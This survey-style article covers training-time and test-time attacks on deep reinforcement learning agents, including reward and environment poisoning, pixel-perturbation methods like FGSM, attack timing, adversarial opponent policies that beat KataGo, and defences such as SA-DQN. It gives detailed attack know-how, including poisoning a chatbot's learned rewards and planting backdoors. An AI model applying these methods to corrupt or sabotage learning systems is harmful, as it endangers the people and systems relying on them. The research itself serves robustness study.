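# Training-time and test-time attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents

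## Reinforcement learning and the two times at which an agent can be attacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and collecting rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The method has produced agents that play Atari games and Go at a superhuman level, and engineers have applied it to robots, driving, trading and power grids. Neural networks have a well-documented weakness in that small deliberate changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can completely change the output. Reinforcement learning adds a second weakness, because the agent learns from whatever rewards and observations it receives, even if they are false. Since early 2017, researchers have studied how attackers can exploit both weaknesses. An attack can take place while the agent is still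 learning or after it has finished.

### The learning loop

Much of the early work used the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, trained an agent on a version with three actions (up, down, stand still) and a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 during play. The state, which is the information the agent uses to choose an action, is a stack of four consecutive screen frames, because a single frame would not show which way the ball is moving.

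Formally, the task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. The agent does not know these probabilities at the start. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action based on what it observes. The agent learns by searching for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Behzadan and Munir set γ to 0.99, so a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 points.

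Their agent was a deep Q-network, or DQN, a design that researchers at DeepMind introduced for Atari games in 2013. The network takes in the four frames and puts out one number per action, the Q-value, which estimates the discounted reward from taking that action now and playing as well as possible afterwards. Usually the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value; with some probability ε it takes a random one instead, in order to explore. The game advances and returns a reward and a next state. The agent stores the whole experience (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory, draws a random batch of old experiences from it, and for each one computes a target:

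$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s', a')$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and Q̂ is an older copy of the network, which the program refreshes only at intervals so that the target does not shift with every weight update. The program then adjusts the weights of Q slightly to reduce $(y - Q(s,a))^2$ and repeats the loop.

An attacker can corrupt training by changing the rewards or frames the agent learns from. Suppose the network rates "up" at 0.50, the reward is 0, and the older copy rates the best action in the next state at 0.60. The target is 0.594, so the update raises the rating of "up". If an attacker changes the stored reward to −1, the target becomes −0.406 and the update lowers the rating of a good move, because the update rule does not distinguish false rewards from true ones. Altered frames can have the same effect. If the older copy rates the best action in them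 at only 0.10, the target falls to 0.099. Behzadan and Munir's agent needed about 1.5 million iterations, some 16 hours, to win 51% of its games against a simple scripted opponent, and an attacker could interfere at any of those iterations.

### Two kinds of attack

The training loop usually ends at deployment, when the developers fix the weights. The agent still chooses an action for each frame, but it no longer updates. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, describe this as the common case, and add that developers of safety-critical systems routinely validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. A false reward is now harmless because no update uses it, but a false frame can still change which of the three Q-values is highest and send the paddle the wrong way.

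A **training-time attack** changes what the victim learns. The harm is stored in the weights, so the victim may misbehave on clean inputs long after the attacker's access ends. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes several aims. An attacker may want to keep the agent from learning the intended policy, or to teach it a particular wrong one, such as driving on the left in a country that drives on the right. An attacker may also want to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present.

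A **test-time attack** acts through the agent's inputs without changing its weights, so it works only while the attacker can influence those inputs. Once the interference stops, the policy performs as well as before, though any harm already done remains. Attackers usually try to reduce the victim's total reward, but some try instead to steer it into a state they have chosen. Demontis and colleagues also count policy theft as a test-time attack, although the attacker only needs to observe the policy's actions in order to imitate them.

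Whether an attack is training-time or test-time depends on whether the agent's weights are still changing, not on whether the agent is in use. Demontis and colleagues note that car manufacturers may periodically update policies in vehicles already on the road. Corrupting the data for such an update is a training-time attack, even though the product is already deployed.

*The Faults in Our π∗s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), the first broad survey of the subject, lists the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the replay memory and the actuators that carry out the agent's actions as points of attack. Corrupting the reward or the memory works only during learning, while manipulating the environment or the sensors can do damage at either time. These points of attack also overlap. If a car's reward depends on its distance from the destination as measured by GPS, a false GPS signal also corrupts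 the reward.

### What the attacker knows and may change

A white-box attacker knows the victim's weights, architecture and training method, and can use them to calculate how each pixel affects the output and push every pixel in the damaging direction. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and usually relies on transferability, which means that an input that fools one network often fools another trained for the same task. The attacker trains a substitute network, computes the changes that fool it, and applies them to the victim's inputs. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that training a substitute from scratch requires access to the original training environment, which an outsider may not have.

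Papers use the term "black-box" for attackers with different amounts of knowledge. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied it to an attacker who had the simulator, the training algorithm, its settings and the network architecture, and lacked only the victim's random starting weights. In a harder variant, the attacker did not know the algorithm or its settings either. Gleave and colleagues' black-box attacker could observe the victim's actions without limit but had no access to its internals. Demontis and colleagues reserve the term for attackers with no internal knowledge and call partial knowledge grey-box, which would make the first of Huang's attackers grey-box. Success rates for "black-box attacks" from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

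The attack budget limits how much the attacker may alter. Without a limit, an attacker could beat a Pong agent by blacking out its screen. Behzadan and Munir describe two limits, one on the number of pixels changed per step and one on how often the attacker may alter a frame. Huang and colleagues limited the size of the change, using some formulas that spread it over every pixel and others that let the attacker concentrate it in a few. Their networks took in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. With a limit of 0.001 per value, the attacker can shift every pixel by an amount that disappears when the image is saved in 8-bit form. An equivalent limit on the total change is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In attacks on training, the budget more often caps the number of rewards or stored experiences that the attacker may corrupt.

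### Why poisoning is hard to spot

Poisoning, or corrupting the data a system learns from, is an old problem in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples drawn from a fixed distribution. Poisoned examples shift that distribution, and defenders have mostly looked for the shift. Behzadan and Munir argue in their survey that this approach does not carry over to reinforcement learning, because an agent changes the distribution of its own data as it explores.

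In Pong, for example, ε starts at 1, so the paddle moves at random and the replay memory fills with short rallies and lost points. Many hours later ε has fallen, the agent returns the ball, and the memory holds long rallies from situations the agent had never reached before. A detector that flags changes in the data would therefore raise false alarms throughout normal training. Comparing the data with a clean run is of limited help, because two clean runs will also differ. Huang and colleagues observe that the training algorithm and even the random starting weights affect which states an agent meets.

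Poisoning becomes harder to detect as it succeeds. Suppose false rewards have taught the agent to keep its paddle out of the lower half of the screen. From then on, the memory records an agent that stays in the upper half, and those records are genuine. Behzadan and Munir add that rewards often arrive late (a chess player may get none until the game is over), so there is no label to check a single move against. Many policies also keep some randomness after training, so an odd action is weak evidence of tampering. These arguments rest on how the learning process works, and only experiments can show how much these difficulties hamper a given detector. In their 2017 paper, Behzadan and Munir had suggested screening incoming frames for regular perturbations, but they left that for future work.

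### How the surveys divide the field

The summary table in Behzadan and Munir's 2018 survey separates test-time attacks from training-time attacks, divides each group into white-box and black-box, and then sorts them by whether the attacker alters the observation, state or reward. It lists eight papers on test-time attacks and three on training-time attacks.

Later surveys sorted attacks differently. One from 2019 divided them into white-box and black-box. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted them by the part of the process under attack (state, action, reward or model) and criticized the 2018 survey for not covering these four properly. Authors sometimes cite both later surveys for the split by phase, which is at best a stretch, because neither uses it as the main division. Ilahi and colleagues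 give the two phases of attack on deep reinforcement learning one sentence in their background section.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the division into state, action, reward and model but added a table with columns for test time and training time, each split into white-box and black-box. Thirteen of its 24 rows are marked in both phases, which overstates how many attacks work in both. For example, Wu and colleagues describe Collective Environment Poisoning as designed specifically for training-time attacks but also mark it under test time. Demontis and colleagues, in a comparable table, assign every attack to only one phase. The two tables also contradict each other in places. Wu and colleagues list an attack by Lee and colleagues on the agent's actions as a black-box training-time attack, while Demontis and colleagues list it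 as a white-box test-time attack.

### A disputed first attack

In Behzadan and Munir's 2017 attack, the attacker wants a Pong agent to lose and can alter the pixels it receives, but cannot change the score or the network. Before the victim starts learning, the attacker trains a separate DQN on the negative of the score to get a losing policy, and sets up a replica of the victim with random weights. At each step of the victim's training, the attacker looks up the action the losing policy would take in the coming state, uses the replica to find a pixel change that makes this action look best, and passes the altered frames to the victim. The replica also keeps learning so that it stays close to the victim. Because the altered frames enter the target y, training moves the victim's weights towards the losing policy. The victim's reward soon dropped below that of an unattacked agent, and it kept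 losing for the rest of the experiment.

In two preliminary tests in the same paper, Behzadan and Munir altered inputs without changing any weights. They took snapshots of a network at intervals during training, drew 100 observations from its replay memory, and altered them to make the snapshot choose a different action. One of their two methods for computing the alterations succeeded every time. More than 70% of the altered inputs also affected a second network trained on the same memory.

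Huang and colleagues, whose paper appeared a few weeks later, described the earlier one as interfering with training to keep the agent "from learning anything meaningful". They called their own work the first to use such altered inputs against an agent at test time. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017), which presents the Pong attack as its authors' earlier work, also places it at training time and reports that the victim's reward diverged at 12 epochs. Yet in their 2018 survey, Behzadan and Munir listed their own 2017 paper on the Pong attack under both phases and called it the first report on test-time vulnerabilities. Demontis and colleagues classify the attack under training time only, while Wu and colleagues classify it under both.

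Both claims to be first can stand because they concern different results. Behzadan and Munir showed first that a Q-network with fixed weights picks the wrong action on altered frames, but they scored single decisions by snapshots of a network still in training. Huang and colleagues measured how much such alterations hurt a finished policy's performance over whole games. Behzadan and Munir designed their main experiment as a training-time attack, but its evidence has a gap. The attacker altered every observation to the end, and they reported no games played after the alterations stopped. The agent's losing record therefore combines any damage to the weights with the immediate effect of the altered frames. Letting the agent play on clean frames would have separated the two.

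A second early paper has also been classified both ways. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) trained a Pong agent until it played optimally before altering its frames. The 2018 survey classifies this as a training-time attack. Demontis and colleagues later classified it as a test-time attack, which is correct by the definitions above. Kos and Song did later retrain the agent on altered frames, which may explain the 2018 survey's classification, but they did so to make the agent more robust.

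## Attacks on trained agents since 2017

Huang and colleagues altered a trained agent's observations using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced in image recognition a few years earlier. FGSM needs only one gradient calculation per frame, so an attacker can use it at every step of a game.

### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose first that the network is a linear function g(x) = w·x, where x is the list of pixel values and w holds one weight per pixel. An attacker who may shift each pixel by at most ε adds a perturbation η, which changes the output by w·η. This change is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so the attacker chooses η = ε sign(w), which raises the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

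A neural network is not linear, but close to a given input its loss function J, which measures how far the output is from a label y, behaves almost as if it were. The gradient of J with respect to the pixels takes the place of w:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The linear case also explains why invisible changes can work. Huang and colleagues' networks take in 28,224 values, so with ε at 0.001 a linear output moves by about 28 times its average absolute weight. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights were equally large, random shifts would typically move the output by about 0.17 times a weight (0.001 × √28,224), which is 168 times less. In practice, Kos and Song similarly found that random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected their Pong agent, while FGSM succeeded at far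 lower levels.

Frames of Pong don't come labeled with the correct move, as an image classifier's training data does with the correct class, so Huang and colleagues used the action that the policy rates highest as the label. They assumed that a well-trained policy is usually right. Raising J then makes that action less likely. A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and a tiny change in the frame usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities, but only to calculate the attack.

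"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" (2017) tested four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three learning algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). TRPO and A3C train a network to output action probabilities directly. For each combination of game and algorithm, the study trained five policies from different random starting weights, kept at most three of the best, and averaged scores over ten plays of the game. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more. DQN policies were the most vulnerable.

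Rounding to 8-bit steps of about 0.0039 erases such a small change, so the attacker must alter the numbers inside the agent's software after the image is digitized. Paint on a road could not produce such a change, although Huang and colleagues suggest that larger perturbations might work that way.

Attacks that concentrated the same total change in a few pixels did the most damage. In one Pong frame, the most effective change of this size was to draw a fake ball below the real one. These concentrated changes also transferred well between policies. In general, perturbations did less harm when computed on a policy other than the victim, and less still if that policy had been trained with a different algorithm. With the concentrated changes, however, using a different algorithm weakened the attack only slightly in most cases.

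### Choosing when to attack

Huang and colleagues altered every frame, which wastes effort and makes detection more likely. In Pong, it hardly matters what the paddle does while the ball is at the other end of the screen. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked for the moments that do matter. A game of L steps has 2^L possible attack schedules, far too many to search, so they used a simple rule based on how strongly the agent prefers one action to another:

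$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s)$$

The attacker alters the frame only if c, the difference between the agent's highest and lowest action probabilities, is at least some threshold β. If the agent gives its three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, c is 0.85 and the moment is probably critical. If the probabilities are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, c is only 0.05 and the attacker waits. The attack pushes the agent towards its least preferred action, using a slower and stronger method than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the time steps reduced the score as much as attacking every step.

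Kos and Song used the agent's estimate of its future reward to time their attacks. About 120 alterations per game timed this way did far more damage than 125 at regular intervals. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method that predicts the consequences of each possible attack before choosing one. The method needed to alter only one step in the driving simulator TORCS and two in Pong or Breakout.

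Lin and colleagues also showed that an attacker can steer an agent to a chosen state. The attacker trains a model to predict future video frames, samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 predicted to end closest to the target, and samples new sequences similar to those. The attacker then alters the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the resulting state. With targets up to 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicted poorly.

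### Training policies to withstand altered observations

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which includes altered observations in the training data. Kos and Song found that a Pong agent retrained this way could resist FGSM, even when the changes were larger than those used in retraining. But FGSM is a weak attack. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) used a stronger one that repeats the gradient step ten times and changes each pixel by at most 1/255. It lowered an ordinary DQN's Pong score from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible. An agent trained with half its frames under attack scored only 10.1 on clean frames and still scored −21 when attacked.

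*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the difficulty of training agents against attacks to errors compounding over a game. Strong attacks can make the task unsolvable, leaving the agent with nothing to learn from, while the agent learns little from weak ones.

Zhang and colleagues began with a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary replaces each true state s with an observation from a permitted set B(s), usually everything within ε of s. The agent acts on the false observation, but the environment's next state depends on the true state and the agent's action. A procedure much like policy evaluation in an ordinary MDP can calculate the strongest adversary for a fixed policy.

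In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any other policy. Zhang and colleagues proved that this fails once an adversary controls the observations. In their three-state example, the normally optimal policy takes one action in the first state and a different one in the other two. The adversary swaps the observations so that the agent always chooses wrongly and earns nothing. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still collects some reward, because the adversary cannot affect it. Zhang and colleagues also proved that there may be no optimal policy, because doing better in one state can mean doing worse in another.

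They could still bound the damage:

$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

V is the policy's expected discounted reward without an adversary, and Ṽ is its expected discounted reward under the strongest one. D_TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the action probabilities change when ŝ replaces s, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The constant α depends on the discount factor γ and the largest reward. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original α was wrong. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, their correction raises α from 19,802 to 20,000, which makes little practical difference. Under those conditions the discounted total always lies between −100 and 100, so with either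 value of α the bound is uninformative unless D_TV is below about 0.01.

The bound is more useful for training, because it identifies a quantity to reduce. For a DQN, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty whenever a permitted alteration could bring another action's Q-value too close to the preferred action's. The resulting agent, SA-DQN, kept its perfect score of 21 in Pong under attack. In the game BankHeist, an ordinary DQN fell from 1,308 points to 56 under attack, while a version of SA-DQN fell from 1,245 to 1,006. Results varied more on simulated robots, where a two-legged humanoid kept over 90% of its reward under the strongest of five attacks but a one-legged hopper lost more than half.

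Later work built on this model. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains the agent and an adversary alternately, holding the other fixed each time. Andam and colleagues derived new bounds in which two rival penalties each appear alongside Zhang's, which helps explain why combining them had worked in practice. They also let the training process adjust the penalty's weight, which earlier researchers had set by trial and error and kept fixed. Other research, including *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), seeks guarantees about how well a policy will perform under attack.

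### False images that look real

All these defences assume that the false observation stays close to the true one. Sun, Liu and colleagues dropped that limit in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their attack, SHIFT, trains a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on clean play to produce a plausible next frame. During the attack, the victim's Q-values steer the generator towards frames that lead to bad actions, and a second network keeps the result realistic. In a driving simulator, one version removes the pedestrians from a crossing. Another feeds the agent a consistent but imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crossing.

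Sun and colleagues tested SHIFT against five defences, including SA-DQN and two that use diffusion models to clean up the observations. In Pong, the imaginary-journey version reduced the agent's score to −20.2 or lower with all five defences. In Freeway, where an undefended agent normally scores 34, an agent with one of the diffusion defences scored 29.0 under a conventional attack limited to 15/255 per pixel and 10.6 under SHIFT. The removal version was weaker when it altered only a quarter of the frames. In the shooting game Doom, one defended agent still scored 65.4, compared with 75.4 for an undefended agent that was not attacked.

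The attacker in these tests had extensive access, including to the true state at every moment, the victim's policy and its defences. But the results show a limit of training for stability. If the attack hides a pedestrian at a crossing, an agent that drives on is responding correctly to what it observes, and a smoother policy would not help it detect the pedestrian. It would need some other source of information. Sun and colleagues note that even one true frame could reveal that the observed journey is false, if it arrived before the harm was done.

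### Attacking through an opponent

Gleave and colleagues objected that attackers can rarely edit an agent's inputs directly. Another driver can change what a self-driving car's camera records only by doing something on the road, and a trader can place orders on an exchange but cannot rewrite other people's. They asked whether an attacker could win just by acting in a shared environment, and called an opponent trained to do this an adversarial policy.

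Once the victim's policy is fixed, finding such an opponent is an ordinary learning problem. In a two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions. If the victim always draws its action from the same policy, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \quad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot|s)$$

T gives the probabilities of the next state, α denotes the adversary, and ν denotes the victim. The remaining problem is a single-player MDP, which the attacker can solve with a standard algorithm and a reward for winning.

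The victims were simulated robots that had trained by self-play, against copies of themselves, for at least 680 million time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many. In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while an adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over, usually without being touched. Blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unusual behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner.

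To find out why the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues masked the runner's view of its opponent by replacing the opponent's position with a fixed value. The masked runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games. But it beat the adversary 99% of the time, so the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner observed.

The attack was less effective in Sumo, where a player loses by falling over. One humanoid victim fell in 88% of games while trying to tackle a kneeling adversary, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. The attack was even less effective with four-legged "ant" robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of their observations (24 numbers for a humanoid's joints, 15 for an ant's). The comparison is weak evidence for this,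 because ants also have different bodies and fall in different ways.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate in You Shall Not Pass to around 10%. A new adversary trained against the improved runner then won at least as often as the original had, but it had to trip the runner instead of confusing it.

### Superhuman Go programs

These robots played below human level, so they might have been vulnerable only because they lacked skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Their adversary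 ran the network during its own search to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attack relied heavily on a technicality, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

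This cyclic attack won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Despite these wins, the attacking program loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. People have also used the same attack against several other leading Go programs.

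In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from cyclic positions. The adversary's win rate fell sharply, but training the adversary further raised it to 47% at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They attacked later KataGo networks that had trained longer on cyclic positions. They ran nine rounds in which a victim and an adversary took turns to improve. They also built a Go program with a vision transformer, in case KataGo's convolutional network caused the vulnerability.

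| Defence | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions (December 2023 network) | New "gift" trick | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on cyclic positions (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
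| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift trick, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating board positions. Every other attack in the table is a variation on the ring. These variations look almost the same to a human player and are equally easy to counter, but the programs had to learn to counter each one separately. The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its weaknesses.

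The defences had some success. The separately trained adversary almost stopped winning once the victim searched more deeply, and defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks, which would require faster ways of finding them.

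In other games, retraining may not protect a victim even against a fixed attack. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems* (2025), the adversaries are neutral third parties in the strategy game StarCraft II. Victims retrained against three such agents never settled on a stable policy and got worse at the normal task. In cooperative games, an adversary rewarded for a low team score can sabotage the task without revealing any of its partner's weaknesses. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a training method that avoids such sabotage, finds real weaknesses in fixed partners and produces more robust agents.

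An attacker can also remove some of the victim's legal actions instead of altering its observations. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested this mainly on agents that had learned small poker games by self-play. In one family of games, removing carefully chosen actions did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Extended training did not help the victims recover.

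## Attacks on the training process, 2017 to 2020

Behzadan and Munir's 2017 attack tried to change what a Pong agent learned by altering its frames. An attacker who can reach the rewards has a more direct route. In some applications those rewards come from strangers. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that learns from users' reactions. A hostile user can answer a compliment with anger, and the chatbot receives a bad reward for a good remark. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who developed SA-DQN.)

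### Poisoned rewards

The victim in their theory uses Q-learning, the method behind the DQN, on a problem small enough for a table to hold one Q-value per state and action. At each step, the attacker sees the table, the agent's move and the reward r, and adds an amount δ of at most Δ in either direction. The agent then updates its table with the false reward:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \delta + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

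The learning rate α sets how much one update changes the value. The attacker wants the agent to adopt a target policy, and counts the steps on which the agent's table still does not match that policy.

The paper's running example is a row of five squares with a goal at the right end. The agent starts next to the goal, loses 0.1 for each move and gains 1 for reaching the goal. Its best policy is always to move right. The attacker wants the agent to move right everywhere except on the leftmost square, where it should keep walking into the wall.

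The attack can work only if Δ is large enough. Adding Δ to every reward raises every Q-value by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which equals Δ/(1 − γ). In the long run, no sequence of false rewards within the limit can move a Q-value further than that from its true value. The attacker can lower the better action's Q-value and raise the other's, so the attack fails if Δ is below (1 − γ)/2 times the gap between them. For example, if there are two actions with true Q-values of 5 and 4 in every state, and γ is 0.9, the threshold is 0.05. With Δ at 0.04, false rewards can shift each value by at most 0.4, which leaves 4.6 against 4.4 at worst, so the agent still learns the right policy.

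Zhang and colleagues establish the upper threshold by constructing an attack. The attacker chooses false Q-values, lowering the better action and raising the target action by Δ/(1 + γ) each, and then computes the rewards that would produce them. A reward equals a Q-value minus γ times the value of the next state. Both terms can shift, so the rewards change by at most (1 + γ) times as much as the Q-values, which is Δ. The attack succeeds if Δ exceeds (1 + γ)/2 times the gap, or 0.95 in the example. With Δ at 1, the better action's value falls to about 4.47 and the target action's rises to about 4.53, so the agent prefers the wrong action.

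Between 0.05 and 0.95, these two results do not determine whether an attack succeeds, which depends on the environment. If the two actions lead to the same next state and differ only in their immediate reward, any value above 0.5 is enough. On the five-square chain, walking into the wall lowers the agent's value by about 0.139, so the thresholds are 0.0069 and 0.132. Attacks with Δ at 0.1, between them, still worked. The experiments used a constant learning rate of 0.9, whereas the theorems assume one that shrinks over time.

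Because both thresholds grow with the gap, Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions beat bad ones by a wide margin. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gap, but would help only if the attacker's limit stayed the same.

### Why it helps to watch the agent

The attack just described fixes the false reward for each state and action in advance, which is slow on the chain. It teaches the agent to move right on every square but the last, so the agent reaches the wall only through random exploration. The agent explores 10% of the time and half of those moves go left, so it steps left with probability 5% and right with probability 95%. The expected wait grows exponentially with the length of the chain, by a factor of about 19 for each extra square.

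An attacker who sees the Q-table can teach the agent temporary behavior. The paper's Fast Adaptive Attack begins with the target state farthest from the start. It uses false rewards to lead the agent there and teach it the target action, then moves to the next farthest state without undoing what the agent has learned. At each step, the attacker calculates a reward change δ large enough to switch the agent's preferred action as soon as possible. On the chain, the agent first learns to walk left and hit the wall, then learns to move right from the other squares.

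Zhang and colleagues proved that this takes a polynomial number of steps in grid worlds, under several conditions. Δ must be large enough to allow every change the attacker needs in full. The attacker also needs the agent's current Q-values, which an outsider would rarely have, and can target only a few states. In the proven bound, each extra target state multiplies part of the time by the number of actions divided by the exploration rate (20 on the chain). To keep the time polynomial, the number of target states can therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of states. The bound is pessimistic, since the adaptive attack's time grew only linearly in experiments on chains of up to 12 squares.

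On the five-square chain with the limit Δ at 0.2, the agent under the fixed scheme had a table the attacker did not want for an average of 9,430 steps out of 100,000. Under the adaptive attack with Δ at 1, the average was 30.4 steps. Part of that difference comes from the larger limit, although the best fixed attacks improved only a little when they had the same limit. A limit of 1 is large, since it equals the reward for reaching the goal. With a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones.

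### Changing where actions lead

Some attackers can change the transitions more easily than the rewards. In inventory management, for example, the next state depends on supply and demand, which a competitor might influence. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, compared poisoning the rewards with poisoning the transitions. In their offline setting, the attacker knows the true MDP and alters it once, and the agent then calculates the best policy for the altered version. The attacker wants the target policy to earn more per step than any other policy, by a chosen margin.

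With four states and two actions, there are already 16 policies, and the number grows exponentially with the number of states. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker needs to check only the policies that differ from the target in a single state, of which there are four here. For each one, the attacker lowers the reward for the differing action until that action is no longer worth taking. Suppose that switching actions in one state would raise the average reward by 0.1 per step, that the margin is also 0.1, and that the agent would then spend a quarter of its time in that state. The attacker must then lower the reward by (0.1 + 0.1)/0.25, or 0.8. In this setting the attacker can make the penalty as large as necessary, so changing rewards can enforce any target policy.

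Attacks that change transitions may not succeed. If every state and action gives nearly the same reward, rerouting the agent barely changes its total reward. The paper's method sends the agent towards the state with the lowest expected return whenever it departs from the target policy, which works only if that return is low enough. In a four-state test, reward attacks succeeded at every margin, while transition attacks became impossible above 0.85. Transition attacks are also harder to compute. With 100 states, finding the smallest effective reward attack took under a second, while finding an approximate transition attack took 157 seconds.

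The attacker can use the same poisoned MDP against an agent that learns from experience, by feeding it the altered rewards or transitions at each step. The offline attack that needs the smallest changes can add up to a large total change here, because it may alter the target actions as well, and the attacker must then keep making changes for as long as the agent takes those actions. If the attacker alters only the other actions, a good learner tries them less and less often, and the average change per step falls towards zero. In an extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the group found that altering rewards and transitions together requires less change overall than altering either alone, and extended the results to agents that discount future rewards, including Q-learners.

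### Rewards with a fixed range

Many real rewards have a fixed range, such as one to five stars, which rules out arbitrarily large penalties. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that reward poisoning can fail under such limits. In their example, an episode lasts two steps, rewards must be between 0 and 1, and the attacker wants the agent always to stay in its current state. In the first state, staying gives a reward of 0.25 and moving to the second state gives 1. In the second state, staying gives 0.6 and moving back gives 1.

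An agent that starts in the first state and takes only target actions earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it moves first and then stays, the attacker can cut the move's reward to 0 but cannot change the 0.6 that follows, because staying is a target action. The agent still earns at least 0.6 by deviating once, so the attack fails.

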